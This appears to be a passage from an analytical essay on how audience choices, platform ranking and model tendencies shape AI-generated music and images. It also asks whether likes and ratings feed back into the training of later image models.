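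Several things lower this figure besides any public rejection of machine-made music. Deezer labels the tracks and keeps them out of its recommendations, so listeners are less likely to come across them. By October 2026 it had excluded more than 42 million of them, according to Deezer's *AI music toggle lets users filter content* (2026), and it planned a setting that would also let users remove them from search.

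The comparison is also uneven because new uploads compete with decades of recorded music. Most new songs by people get few plays too. A fairer test would follow human and AI tracks uploaded on the same day and give both the same chance of being recommended.

Fraud has the opposite effect on the figure. Deezer (2026) classed up to 85% of streams of AI tracks in 2025 as fraudulent, meaning they came from attempts to collect royalties rather than real listening. If AI tracks had 2% of all streams and 85% of those were fake, real listening to them would be about 0.3% of all streams. This is only a rough estimate because the two percentages cover different periods.

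A stock-photo agency could provide a similar measure for images by comparing the share of AI-generated images among its new uploads with their share of the licences it sells. Sales would be a stronger signal than streams because buyers pay and have a use in mind. But the agency's search ranking, labels and prices would affect the result, just as Deezer's rules affect its figures.

### Four causes of the same picture

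Steampunk cities could become more common on an image-sharing site for several reasons. People may like them, the site's ranking may show them more often, users may repeat prompt words from a guide or from each other, or the model may add brass and cogwheels whenever a prompt leaves room for them. Any of these would produce the same rise in steampunk pictures, and all four may be at work together.

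Researchers could separate some of these influences if they had data from each stage. For example, steampunk might make up 10% of the images the model generates from neutral prompts, 15% of all the images users generate, 20% of those they post and 30% of those viewers are shown. The 10% would reflect the model's own tendency. The rise to 15% would come from what users ask for, the rise to 20% from what they choose to post, and the rise to 30% from the platform's ranking. Likes per view would then give some indication of what viewers prefer.

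Outside researchers generally see only the posted pictures and the reactions to them. Youngblood and colleagues acknowledge that they can't use their data to separate people's biases from those of the model and the platform. Zhou and Lee can't see the pictures that people discarded. DiResta and Goldstein had view counts only for the few posts that Facebook lists.

Even with full records, the causes would be hard to separate because they reinforce each other. A ranking program learns from early likes, people come to like what they see often, and they then write prompts for more of it. Controlled experiments such as Music Lab removed this feedback for some participants by hiding popularity from them. A platform could do the same for a small share of its visitors by showing them randomly selected pictures and recording what they like.

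### Whether audience choices reach later models

For an audience's choices to reach a later model, somebody has to collect them and use them in training.

Besides Picsart's use of remixes and Midjourney's personalisation, there are other documented cases of developers using people's reactions to images. Meta used likes as one of the filters for choosing Emu's fine-tuning pictures, and volunteers' ratings on Discord influenced which images trained the first Stable Diffusion. In each case, a developer decided which signal to collect and how to use it.

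Public posts make such data easy to collect. McCormack and colleagues gathered 2.84 million records from Midjourney's public channels in 16 days, including users' requests to enlarge or vary a picture. Artbreeder's images are in the public domain. McCormack and colleagues also describe other researchers' proposal to train models further on highly rated prompts, and warn that this would reinforce popular clichés. Neither the proposal nor the availability of the data shows that a company trained on it.

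Hobbyists adapt open models to draw a particular subject or style reliably and share the adapted models on sites like Civitai. Zhou and Lee suggest that these models may help to explain why adopters' pictures grew more alike. If hobbyists build models around whatever is already popular, and other users download the popular ones, a community's taste can also enter the models it uses without any company collecting votes. None of these studies traced this process from likes to a particular model.

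Pictures gathered from the web without people's reactions are weaker evidence of what people chose. Popular pictures may appear in more places and so be more likely to be collected, but developers such as the LongCat team remove duplicates or generated images, which reduces much of that advantage. Deliberately collecting pictures with their reactions preserves more of what people chose. It also lets the developer control some of the conditions, as Picsart's team did to keep the poster's fame from affecting its counts.
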